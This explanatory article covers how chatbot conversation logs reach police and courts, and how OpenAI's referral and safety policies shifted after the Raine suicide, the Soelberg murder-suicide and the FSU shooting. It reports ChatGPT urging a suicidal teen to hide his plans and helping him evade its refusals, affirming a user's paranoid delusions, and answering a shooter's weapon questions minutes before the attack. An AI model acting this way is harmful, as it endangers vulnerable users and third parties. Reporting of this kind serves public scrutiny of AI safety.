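# Chatbot conversations as evidence after suicides and shootings, and how public reaction changed AI companies' safety rules

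## How chatbot conversations reach the police and the public

ChatGPT, run by the American company OpenAI, and Claude, run by its competitor Anthropic, are chatbots, programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language. Every conversation leaves a chat log, the stored record of what the user typed and what the program answered. People use chatbots for homework and office work, but also to talk about loneliness, anger and death. In recent years some of those conversations have become public after suicides, murders and mass shootings. Some people were angry that a company reads private conversations and may call the police, while others were angry that a company had noticed a future killer months before the attack and alerted no one.

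A chatbot company can read its users' conversations because its computers need the text of a question to answer it, whereas some messaging apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. OpenAI keeps the chats on a personal account until the user deletes them, according to *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a Washington Post guide reprinted in the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic say they erase deleted chats from their servers within 30 days in most cases. OpenAI makes exceptions when the law requires it to keep the data and when it has closed the account for breaking its rules, so deletion is least reliable for the users most likely to interest the police.

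Nobody has a full count of how often chatbot logs reach the police or the public. A Washington Post investigation, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), found 12 court cases from the previous two years in which chatbot logs came up. The true number is probably higher, since neither police nor the parties to a civil suit have to show a court everything they collect.

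### Six routes out of a private account

The table gives the position in the United States, where most of the known cases arose.

| Route | Who decides | Legal check |
|---|---|---|
| Police search a phone or computer | The owner, by consenting, or else a judge | A warrant, unless the owner consents |
| Police serve a warrant on the company | A judge; the company checks that the order is valid | A warrant for the conversations themselves; a subpoena is enough for names and payment details |
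| Police make an emergency request | The company | No judge; there must be a danger of death or serious injury |
| A family releases the log | The family | None in advance |
| A party to a lawsuit obtains or files the log | The parties, under a judge's supervision | The rules on exchanging evidence |
| The company refers the user to the police | The company | No judge; the company's own test, within the limits of privacy law |

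In criminal cases, police often get the chat log from the user's own phone, and often with the user's permission. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally lets people refuse a phone search until police have a warrant, but most people consent anyway, Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Springfield, Missouri, consented to a search when police suspected him of damaging 17 parked cars in August 2025. Officers found messages he had sent to ChatGPT on the night of the damage, in which he described smashing cars and asked whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation.

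An earlier case had already brought the practice to national attention. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Six days later police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reported that investigators still had a laptop, a phone and a watch to go through. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). Because the news came from a police briefing, the police chose which of Livelsberger's questions the public heard about.

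When police lack the device, or want a fuller record, they can request the conversations from the company. In its policy on government requests, which took effect in January 2026, OpenAI promises to give US police conversations only under a warrant or its equivalent (OpenAI, 2026). The request must identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek an order. Anthropic, like OpenAI, treats conversations differently from basic account details.

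Government requests to OpenAI for user content are still few, but they are growing fast. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024, 10 of which led to disclosure. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted 75, and 62 led to disclosure. It received 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, about 11 times as many as 18 months earlier. The totals don't show how much of this rise comes from greater police interest and how much from growth in the number of users.

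Unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts from a suspect, a "reverse prompt warrant" starts from words typed into a chatbot and requires the company to identify who typed them. By October 2025, one such warrant to OpenAI, limited to a single user, had become public. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law center at Stanford University, asked that month whether prosecutors would now look for a judge willing to sign one without that limit, and whether OpenAI could search all its users' chats for a phrase. OpenAI's policy of demanding an identified account is an obstacle to a broader warrant, but a court might override it.

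Police can make an emergency request for data without a judge's approval. The officer has to explain the danger, why there is no time to get a warrant, and how the data would help prevent the harm. The Stored Communications Act, the US law that limits when certain online services may disclose users' stored messages, has an exception for such emergencies. OpenAI decides whether to disclose the data. It received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28.

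After a suicide there is usually no crime to prosecute, so there is no criminal trial to make the chat logs public. In the best-known cases, the family released them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had discussed his plans for self-harm with ChatGPT before he died in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone and published extracts in a lawsuit against OpenAI that August. Megan Garcia had done much the same in 2024, when she sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Families don't need official approval to release conversations this way. They also choose the extracts, and a family that is suing has reason to choose ones that help its case.

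Lawsuits can expose logs even when nobody has died and no chatbot company is involved. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a teenager, R.K.C. in the court papers, who sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over what he called years of social media addiction. The companies' lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including a question about something his father had said. In a Michigan dispute between a tire salesman and his former employer, the salesman's lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices. The employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether his email provider could recover a message he had deleted. A litigant can also subpoena OpenAI, which says it notifies the user first where it legally can.

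The law does not protect conversations with a chatbot as it does conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use a fraud suspect's chats with Claude about his defense. One reason, according to NAAG's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026), was that his lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with chatbots should have the same legal protection as those with doctors and lawyers.

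The sixth route is a referral, in which a company decides to tell the police about a user without a warrant or a request. OpenAI's referral threshold is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Anthropic's wording, as reported by the Daily Herald, is looser. The company must sincerely believe that it has to share the information to prevent serious harm to people or property. OpenAI's published figures cover police requests but not referrals, and the company declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it had reported.

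### How a company screens conversations

No company has the staff to read everything its users type, so software screens the text first. A program called a classifier scores text for a category, such as planning violence, and flags the conversation or account when the score passes a set level. Staff then read the flagged conversation and decide what to do. They may find nothing wrong, or they may ban the user, which means closing the account for breaking the company's rules. In the rare case that meets the referral threshold, the company also tells the police. A later section explains in detail how ChatGPT's version works.

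A reviewer can ban a user for breaking the rules, but referring the user to the police requires a belief that a real person is in imminent danger. OpenAI concluded that the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia had broken its rules, but not that anyone was in imminent danger, so it closed the account and did not tell the Canadian police.

The second judgment is hard because real attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 is planning violence, and that a classifier catches 99% of those planners while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. Among 10 million users there are 100 planners, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless people, known as false positives, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Raising the score needed for a flag would spare many of the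 harmless people but miss some of the planners. Human reviewers have to find the 99 planners among all the flagged users, with little to go on except the text.

### Why people confide in chatbots

People are often very frank with chatbots. A chatbot answers at any hour, and no other person appears to be present. Adam Woody, one of Schaefer's lawyers, said that such conversations hold thoughts people "don't believe anybody else is going to see." Mike Morgan, whose firm represented R.K.C., said that teenagers may type what they would not say to a parent, a friend or a therapist.

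People tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine, because they explain the background to get a useful answer and then reply to what comes back. Price thinks this makes a log far more revealing than a list of searches, because it leaves "no guessing at what your thought process is and what you intended". He is right about the thought process, at least for people who write as openly as Schaefer did. It is less clear that a log shows what someone intended, and the best test of that so far is the prosecution over the Palisades fire.

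### What a log can prove

The Palisades fire killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025 and destroyed more than 6,800 structures. That October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Jonathan Rinderknecht, a former resident of the area, in *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint*. The complaint, *USA v. Rinderknecht* (2025), accused him of maliciously destroying property by fire. Prosecutors said he had started a brush fire early on New Year's Day and that it smoldered underground for a week until strong winds revived it.

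Luciano-Adams (2026) reported from the courtroom, in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*, that investigators obtained more than 40 warrants for Rinderknecht's home, car and digital records. The lead agent went through more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT and testified that Rinderknecht had used it as a diary. He had asked the chatbot why he was so angry all the time and complained to it about the rich and about climate change.

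At the first trial, in June 2026, prosecutors used this material to argue that he wanted revenge on society. They showed jurors his request, typed six months before the fire, for a picture of people running from a burning forest, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reported that he had cursed at the chatbot when it told him such scenes were too violent. He had also asked whether he could be held responsible for a fire that his dropped cigarette had caused, according to TechSpot (2026).

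All of this could also be innocent. The pictures were about inequality and environmental ruin, and plenty of people who paint or write about those subjects depict burning cities. The cigarette question could have come just as easily from a frightened man wondering whether he had caused an accident as from an arsonist preparing an excuse. Judge Anne Hwang told the jury that the ChatGPT records were not evidence that the defendant had set the fire. Jurors could consider them only for motive, state of mind or intent.

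That jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve jurors favoring acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). Lawyers and academics who spoke to the Daily Journal for *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026) doubted that the AI evidence had affected jurors as prosecutors hoped. A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on both arson counts on November 20, 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) reports that sentencing is set for March 17, 2027. The conviction does little to show that the chat log persuaded jurors, because those at the retrial pointed to his own testimony as key evidence, according to Eastman's *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026).

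Chat logs are better evidence of past events than of future ones. Schaefer's messages described damage that police could inspect. A message about the future describes nothing they can inspect yet, and someone who is plotting a novel, furious or morbidly curious can write the same sentences as someone with a real plan. Investigators who already know what happened can also search thousands of exchanges for the few that seem to predict it. Steve Haney, Rinderknecht's lawyer, made this argument about his client's searches for Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive. The agent conceded that he saw no connection between such searches and arson.

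The same log also contained something much closer to a threat. The agent testified that in the summer of 2025, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for the home address of the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash and said he was going to kill him. He also asked whether the man had security cameras and whether his children were at home. These messages came months after the fire and prove nothing about it, but someone reviewing the account at the time would have had to find them in a long record of grievance and decide whether he meant them.

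Evidence outside the chat log often settles the question. In May 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida user who had talked to ChatGPT since March about raping and killing his former girlfriend. The FBI passed the report to local police, who identified the woman and only then learned that he had been sending her anonymous, menacing texts since they broke up. Zhou pleaded guilty in August to charges based on both the chats and the texts, and received eight years' probation.

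## Two deaths in 2025 and OpenAI's first detailed public account of calling the police

On August 26, 2025, about nine months before it told the FBI about Darren Zhou, OpenAI first explained in detail when it might report a user to the police. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company the same day over the death of their son Adam. He had talked to ChatGPT for months about killing himself but had threatened nobody else, so the police-referral policy OpenAI described would not have covered him.

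### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam lived in Orange County, California, and began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024, around the time a health problem led him to switch to online classes. By late November he was telling it that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life. According to The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), the chatbot at first answered with sympathy and encouraged him to think about what mattered to him. In January it gave him information about suicide methods when he asked. From March he told it about suicide attempts. He died on April 11, aged 16.

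Adam Raine's parents had not known that he was suicidal. Matthew Raine said in his *Written Testimony* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee that the family got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media. The ChatGPT app lists past conversations by title, and one title led him to months of messages about suicide, which he read for hours. Maria Raine, a social worker and therapist, then read them too and concluded that ChatGPT had killed her son. "We only found out by chance," her husband told the senators. They would not have found the chats in the app if Adam had deleted them.

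The Raines' suit, which also names Sam Altman, is the first known wrongful death case against OpenAI, according to The New York Times. The parents claim that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model Adam used, was a defective product. They say it remembered personal details, agreed with him and kept the conversation going until it had displaced the people who might have helped. In late March, he wrote that he wanted someone in the family to discover his plans and stop him. ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The parents also accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

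The Raines argue that OpenAI could have acted. They allege that its moderation software scored Adam's messages as he sent them and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into later ones, had recorded that he was 16, but nobody ended a conversation or told his parents.

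No court has tested these figures, and it is unclear how much OpenAI's staff could have known from them. The Raines attribute at least one score to the company's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use, so their lawyers may have produced some of the numbers by running Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the counts would show what OpenAI's software could recognize, but not whether any flag reached a person at the time. The software also scored a photograph Adam uploaded in his last hours at 0% for self-harm, though his parents regard the photograph as plain evidence of his intentions.

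Adam's parents also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did, and this figure has been widely publicized. It is a poor measure of how much ChatGPT encouraged suicide, because messages that offer a suicide hotline also mention suicide. The 23 high-confidence flags are stronger evidence, because they came from one account over months and the system had recorded the user as a minor. Before basing a rule on that pattern, a company would still need to know how many other teenagers' accounts show it.

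### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's two main arguments: that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had suicidal thoughts for years before first using it. OpenAI also said he had described repeatedly reaching out, in his last weeks, to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

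The company also blamed Adam for breaking its rules. Gizmodo reported that he lacked the parental permission required at his age, and that the rules forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). Edelson's argument is stronger than OpenAI's on the safety measures, because ChatGPT itself had suggested the false explanation that Adam used to get past its refusals.

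OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help could be accurate and still not refute the complaint. The New York Times found in the extracts that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to confide in someone, but discouraged him from doing so at some of the most important moments. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused his death. Adam was also taking medication, studying alone at home and reading dark fiction. Jonathan Singer, an expert in suicide prevention at Loyola University Chicago, told the newspaper that with suicide "it's rarely one thing." Even if the log proved that the chatbot failed him badly, it might not settle whether a better one would have kept him alive.

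Each side has accused the other of presenting the record unfairly. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the parents had quoted selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. In a December 17 update, it reported that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. The family would have had little reason to open most of the record if it had hidden the passages most damaging to its case, although the part it wanted sealed could still matter.

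### What OpenAI disclosed on August 26

*Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day of the suit, does not mention Adam. The company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to do so at once. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, told staff about Adam's death in an internal message, pointed them to the post and acknowledged that safeguards had failed in some of the chatbot's responses to him.

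Most of the post is about what ChatGPT does when a user seems suicidal. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and direct people to outside help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers block answers that break these rules, with stricter settings for minors, but none of these measures involves telling another person.

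OpenAI described a different process for threats to others. When it detects someone planning to harm another person, it sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage rules. The team can ban the user, and if the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

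OpenAI said it was already doing this review, so the Raines' suit cannot have created it. The suit and the press coverage may well explain why the public heard of it that day. Before then, users would have had trouble working out that it existed. The New York Times asked when a person might read a conversation, and a spokeswoman pointed to a help page that listed four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, a request from the user, legal requirements, and improving the model unless the user had opted out. The first could cover a planned attack, but few readers would have guessed that the review might lead to a call to the police.

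In the post, OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" in long ones. The Raines cite OpenAI's own test results. When testers put a single harmful request to GPT-4o, it handled questions about self-harm instructions correctly every time. In tests with several rounds of conversation, which are closer to how Adam used it, the rate fell to 73.5%.

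Length may not explain everything. Annika Schoene, an AI safety researcher at Northeastern University, tried to get advice on self-harm from five chatbots. The free version of ChatGPT kept refusing and referred her to a help line, while the paid version gave her dangerous information. Adam had been paying for his account since January 2025. Schoene told The New York Times that she had sent her findings to OpenAI in May 2025, the month after Adam died, and had heard nothing back.

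### Why report threats to others but not suicide?

The only reason OpenAI gave for keeping suicidal users' conversations from the police was that what people tell ChatGPT is unusually private. Privacy alone can't justify treating these conversations differently from threats against others, which are just as private. OpenAI could have made a better case by arguing that the target of a threat doesn't know about the danger and never agreed to bear it, so someone else has to give the warning. With suicide, the person at risk is the one whose confidence the company would break, and people who expect the police to come may stop confiding at all.

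False positives would also be a problem if OpenAI called the police about users at risk of suicide, because many more people mention suicide than go on to kill themselves. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Altman estimated the next month that perhaps 1,500 people a week talk to it about suicide and then kill themselves, a figure Raine repeated to the Senate. That is about two in every million weekly users.

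The case against OpenAI's choice is that suicide prevention workers sometimes act without the caller's agreement. Shelby Rowe, who directs the Suicide Prevention Resource Center at the University of Oklahoma, told The New York Times that crisis line workers learn to recognize when someone needs an intervention or a welfare check. She said that from a chatbot, "you're going to get empathy, but you're not going to get help." Other experts wanted companies to have staff read the conversations of users who seem distressed.

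A member of OpenAI's safety team told the newspaper that an earlier, more cautious version of the chatbot gave a hotline number when suicide came up and would not discuss it further. Experts advised the company that continuing to talk might help more, and users disliked the abrupt ending. So OpenAI let the chatbot continue the conversation and also give the hotline number. As a result, the chatbot had much longer conversations with suicidal people, and nobody else would know about them.

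A rule about threats to others would have changed nothing for Adam, however well the classifiers and reviewers worked. A rule that covered self-harm might have applied to him in March, when he began describing his attempts. Even then, his parents would have been more obvious people to call than the police. He lived with both of them, one was a therapist, and neither knew what was happening. His mother complained to The New York Times that no system existed to alert her. Her lawsuit seeks orders including one that would require OpenAI to tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. None of the orders would require OpenAI to report to the police, although Matthew Raine told senators that the company had called neither the authorities nor the parents.

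In its August post, OpenAI promised parental controls "soon" and said it was considering letting users name a trusted person whom ChatGPT could contact in severe cases.

### The anger about privacy

Many readers paid more attention to the few sentences about the police. Al-Sibai collected their reactions for the technology site Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The title overstates the policy a little, since OpenAI had written that it "may" refer a case after human review. The article gathers comments from people who objected, so it shows what the objections were but not how most users felt.

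The broadest objection was to surveillance. Katherine Pickering Antonova, a historian of Russia at Queens College, joked, in cruder words, that Stalin would have been delighted. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer and blogger, recalled Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about technology companies' cooperation with US intelligence. On that basis, he thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was already passing interesting conversations to the government, though nothing OpenAI had disclosed supported this. A more modest prediction in the article was that companies that start by reporting one kind of danger come under pressure to report more. OpenAI did change its referral threshold in 2026, after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, as a later section describes.

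Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would know where a user was, and what would stop someone from posing as an enemy and typing threats to get armed police to raid that person's home, a practice called swatting. The German technology news site heise online raised similar questions in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. It asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers who had opted out of AI training, and wondered whether the company would contact police where the user lived or where OpenAI was based. It had received no answer when it published. Human review only partly addresses these concerns. A reviewer can clear a novelist whom the classifier has flagged, but a hoaxer who writes convincing threats may fool even a careful reviewer.

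Several critics thought the police would make things worse. "Ah yes involve the police," wrote John Darnielle, a novelist and musician. "That'll surely help." Al-Sibai pointed to a man police had killed earlier in 2025 during a mental health crisis that she linked to AI. OpenAI's policy already avoided this danger for users who were only suicidal. The objection is stronger for users who are both delusional and threatening, because they might meet the referral threshold and also be especially likely to panic when officers arrive.

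Al-Sibai also saw a contradiction with Altman's own call for conversations with ChatGPT to be confidential. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, since therapists can also break confidentiality when a patient poses a serious danger to someone else. But a therapist normally explains that limit at the start, whereas OpenAI told ChatGPT's users about its limit in the middle of a long blog post. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, saw a particular problem for lawyers like him, who often write about crimes for work and might use an AI tool to do it.

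Others objected that OpenAI was reporting users instead of repairing its product. Michelle Martin, a labor researcher at Harvard Law School, wrote that the "surveillance, theft and death machine" was recommending more surveillance to make up for the death. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, blamed the people suing OpenAI and campaigning against it in the press. He argued that they had demanded guardrails for mentally ill users and that this was the predictable result. His explanation doesn't fit the Raines' suit, because OpenAI described the review as current practice on the day they filed. Earlier lawsuits and news reports could have prompted it.

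The dispute over who reads conversations reached the courts in September 2026, when two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarizes their allegation that OpenAI misled them about privacy because workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. The lawsuit alleges far more reading than the August post's reference to a small team suggests.

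### The killing of Suzanne Eberson Adams

Days after OpenAI's post, The Wall Street Journal reported on a ChatGPT user who had killed another person. In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former Yahoo executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut (Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over teen's suicide*). He had been talking to ChatGPT for months about people he believed were plotting against him.

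The chatbot agreed with him, according to the lawsuit that Adams's estate filed that December. Fortune (2025) reported exchanges in which ChatGPT accepted that a printer in the house was spying on him, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. It told him people were targeting him because of his divine powers. The estate says ChatGPT also portrayed delivery drivers and shop workers as enemies. Soelberg's son Erik said ChatGPT had put his grandmother "at the heart of that delusional, artificial reality" (Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025)).

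Although Soelberg killed his mother, the policy on threats to others would probably have missed him as well, judging by the conversations that have become public. Fortune noted that they contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. OpenAI's reviewers were looking for users who planned to hurt someone, while Soelberg wrote about people he thought were out to hurt him. Reporting every user with paranoid beliefs would send police to many frightened people who will never harm anyone.

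OpenAI's post did discuss delusions, but it proposed a different remedy. Its example was a user who has gone two nights without sleep and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger and even reinforce the belief, and said it was working on an update to bring such a user back to reality. For someone like Soelberg, an answer that questioned his belief in a plot against him might have helped more than a flag, because there would have been no threat to report.

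The missing part of the log could change this assessment. Adams's estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. OpenAI reportedly cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason, and it had no clear policy on what happens to a user's data after death (Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*). The estate's lawsuit, First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with another wrongful death suit*, 2025), also names Microsoft, which the estate says approved GPT-4o before its release.

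Adam Raine's parents could read all his conversations on his phone. The account in the Adams case belonged to her killer, so her estate's lawyers can quote only what is already public unless OpenAI or a judge gives them more. Just over two weeks before the estate sued, OpenAI had complained that the Raines' extracts lacked context and insisted that the court see the whole record. The estate was also asking for a complete record. If the full history contains a threat, it would show whether OpenAI's software flagged the threat and whether anyone read it. If it contains no threats, it would support the view that a policy based on threats could not have protected Adams.

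### Parental controls and the first alerts

OpenAI's position on suicide began to change within three weeks of its August post, at least for minors. On September 16, 2025, the day Matthew Raine testified, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Raine criticized the company's earlier announcements, telling the senators that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing in a week and was now asking for 120 days to report on its improvements.

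OpenAI released the parental controls on September 29. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as memory. OpenAI also promised to have a small, specially trained team review cases where its software detects possible signs of self-harm. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. The company warned that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that this was better than staying silent. It was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

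This extended human review to suicide risk. In August, OpenAI had described such review only for threats to others. The Raines' case likely sped up the change, given the timing and how closely the feature resembled what they had asked for. The case probably did not start the work, since OpenAI was already promising parental controls on the day they sued.

An alert of this kind might have helped Adam, whose messages in March described attempts his parents knew nothing about. But it would have worked only if they had linked his account, and they thought he was using ChatGPT for homework. In *Questions for the Record*, Matthew Raine (2025) told senators in October that Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, had gotten around the new controls within minutes. Raine objected to making parents responsible for a product he considered unsafe, and said ChatGPT should not have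 conversations about self-harm with minors at all.

The alerts did not cover adults such as Soelberg, who was 56, so OpenAI had no one to notify about him except the police. It later introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets adults choose someone for OpenAI to alert. OpenAI alerts that person only when there is a serious risk of self-harm.

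## The Florida State University shooting and the criminal investigation of OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, six days after Adam Raine died, a gunman opened fire in and around the student union at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. In about three minutes he killed Robert Morales, who ran the campus dining service, and Tiru Chabba, who worked for the food service company Aramark. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports six wounded, while some other reports give five. Police shot the suspect, a 20-year-old student named Phoenix Ikner, in the jaw and arrested him. He has pleaded not guilty to two charges of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, according to Newsday.

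Ikner had been using ChatGPT almost daily for about a year. On the morning of the attack he asked it practical questions, and it answered them. Soelberg's published conversations, by contrast, contain no plan to hurt anyone. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced what appears to be the first criminal investigation of OpenAI.

### How the conversations became public

OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed to be Ikner's and told the police about it without being asked. It is unclear how prosecutors then got the full chat log. They could have used a warrant, or police could have copied it from one of Ikner's devices. By July 31, 2025, prosecutors had listed more than 270 ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI images as exhibits, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys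 claim*.

The public read the log in April 2026, before any jury had seen it. The Leon County State Attorney's Office, which is prosecuting Ikner, gave the messages to local television stations and to the Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news site. One station got them through a public records request, as ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) explains. There were more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, and many were about sex or Ikner's looks and had little relevance to the charges. Reporters chose which messages to publish, whereas in the Raine case the parents had made that choice.

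State Attorney Jack Campbell told WPTV that he would not comment on the ChatGPT evidence "until we're in the courtroom". His office had already released the chat log to reporters.

### What ChatGPT told Ikner

Most of the log is about everyday life. The Florida Phoenix describes questions about homework, haircuts, weight loss and how to talk to women. Ikner uploaded photographs of himself and asked whether he was fat or ugly. From late March 2024 he repeatedly mentioned suicide, and the night before the shooting he wrote that God had given up on him. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a counselor or a crisis line.

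He was also interested in political violence. In 2024 he asked whether Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had been right. In March 2025 he asked about terrorism and about the shootings at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech. A student writing an essay could have asked most of these questions, and he also asked about history, Christianity and video games.

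Ikner's messages on the morning of the shooting are harder to explain away. Shortly after 9 a.m. he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. He then asked how many victims it takes to attract national coverage, what happens to school shooters in court, when the student union was busiest, and how to operate a shotgun and a handgun. He asked his last question, about the shotgun's safety catch, three minutes before the attack. ChatGPT answered in detail. During an exchange about ammunition it asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?", but only to offer a better recommendation.

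OpenAI's defense is that the answers were factual and that anyone could have found the same information on the internet. This is true of most of them. Gun makers publish manuals, newspapers cover the trials of school shooters, and an FSU student can see that the union is busy at lunchtime. ChatGPT mainly added convenience. It explained the safety catch on his particular kind of shotgun and offered to adjust the answer if he had another model. But it went further once, when Ikner suggested a number of victims at FSU and ChatGPT told him that such a shooting would almost certainly make the national news. He could easily have guessed this, but no website would have given him that answer about an attack that had not happened.

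The defense also does not address the order of the questions. ChatGPT received two questions from one account within three hours, first about how the country would react to a shooting on the user's own campus and then about how a gun's safety catch works. A gun shop clerk who explains a safety catch reveals nothing secret, but if the customer had asked him the first question that same morning, most people would expect the clerk to stop helping and call someone.

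It is uncertain whether ChatGPT's answers changed the outcome. According to investigators cited by ClickOrlando, Ikner used both guns, but other accounts list the shotgun as unused. If those accounts are right, the answer about the shotgun that ChatGPT gave him three minutes before the attack did not contribute to any injuries.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". An exchange unrelated to the shooting makes that hard to accept for the whole chat log. Ikner had told ChatGPT that he was talking online to a 15-year-old Italian girl, and it had warned him about the law. When he later asked how to get intimate pictures from his long-distance girlfriend, it drafted a request for him. The Florida Phoenix thought ChatGPT had either forgotten the girl's age or assumed the girlfriend was someone else.

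### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier announced a general investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026, days after the log came out. On April 21 he announced a criminal investigation, saying that if a person had given Ikner the same answers, "we would be charging them with murder". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said ChatGPT had advised Ikner on what type of gun to use, which ammunition fitted it and whether it would work at short range. The exchanges that reporters have quoted support the point about ammunition better than the suggestion that ChatGPT chose the gun.

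The legal theory is that ChatGPT was an accomplice. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, cited a state law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Florida can't prosecute a chatbot, so it is investigating the company and the people who run it. Uthmeier promised to look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He said that if individuals knew such events might happen and put profit first, they should be held accountable.

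His office subpoenaed:

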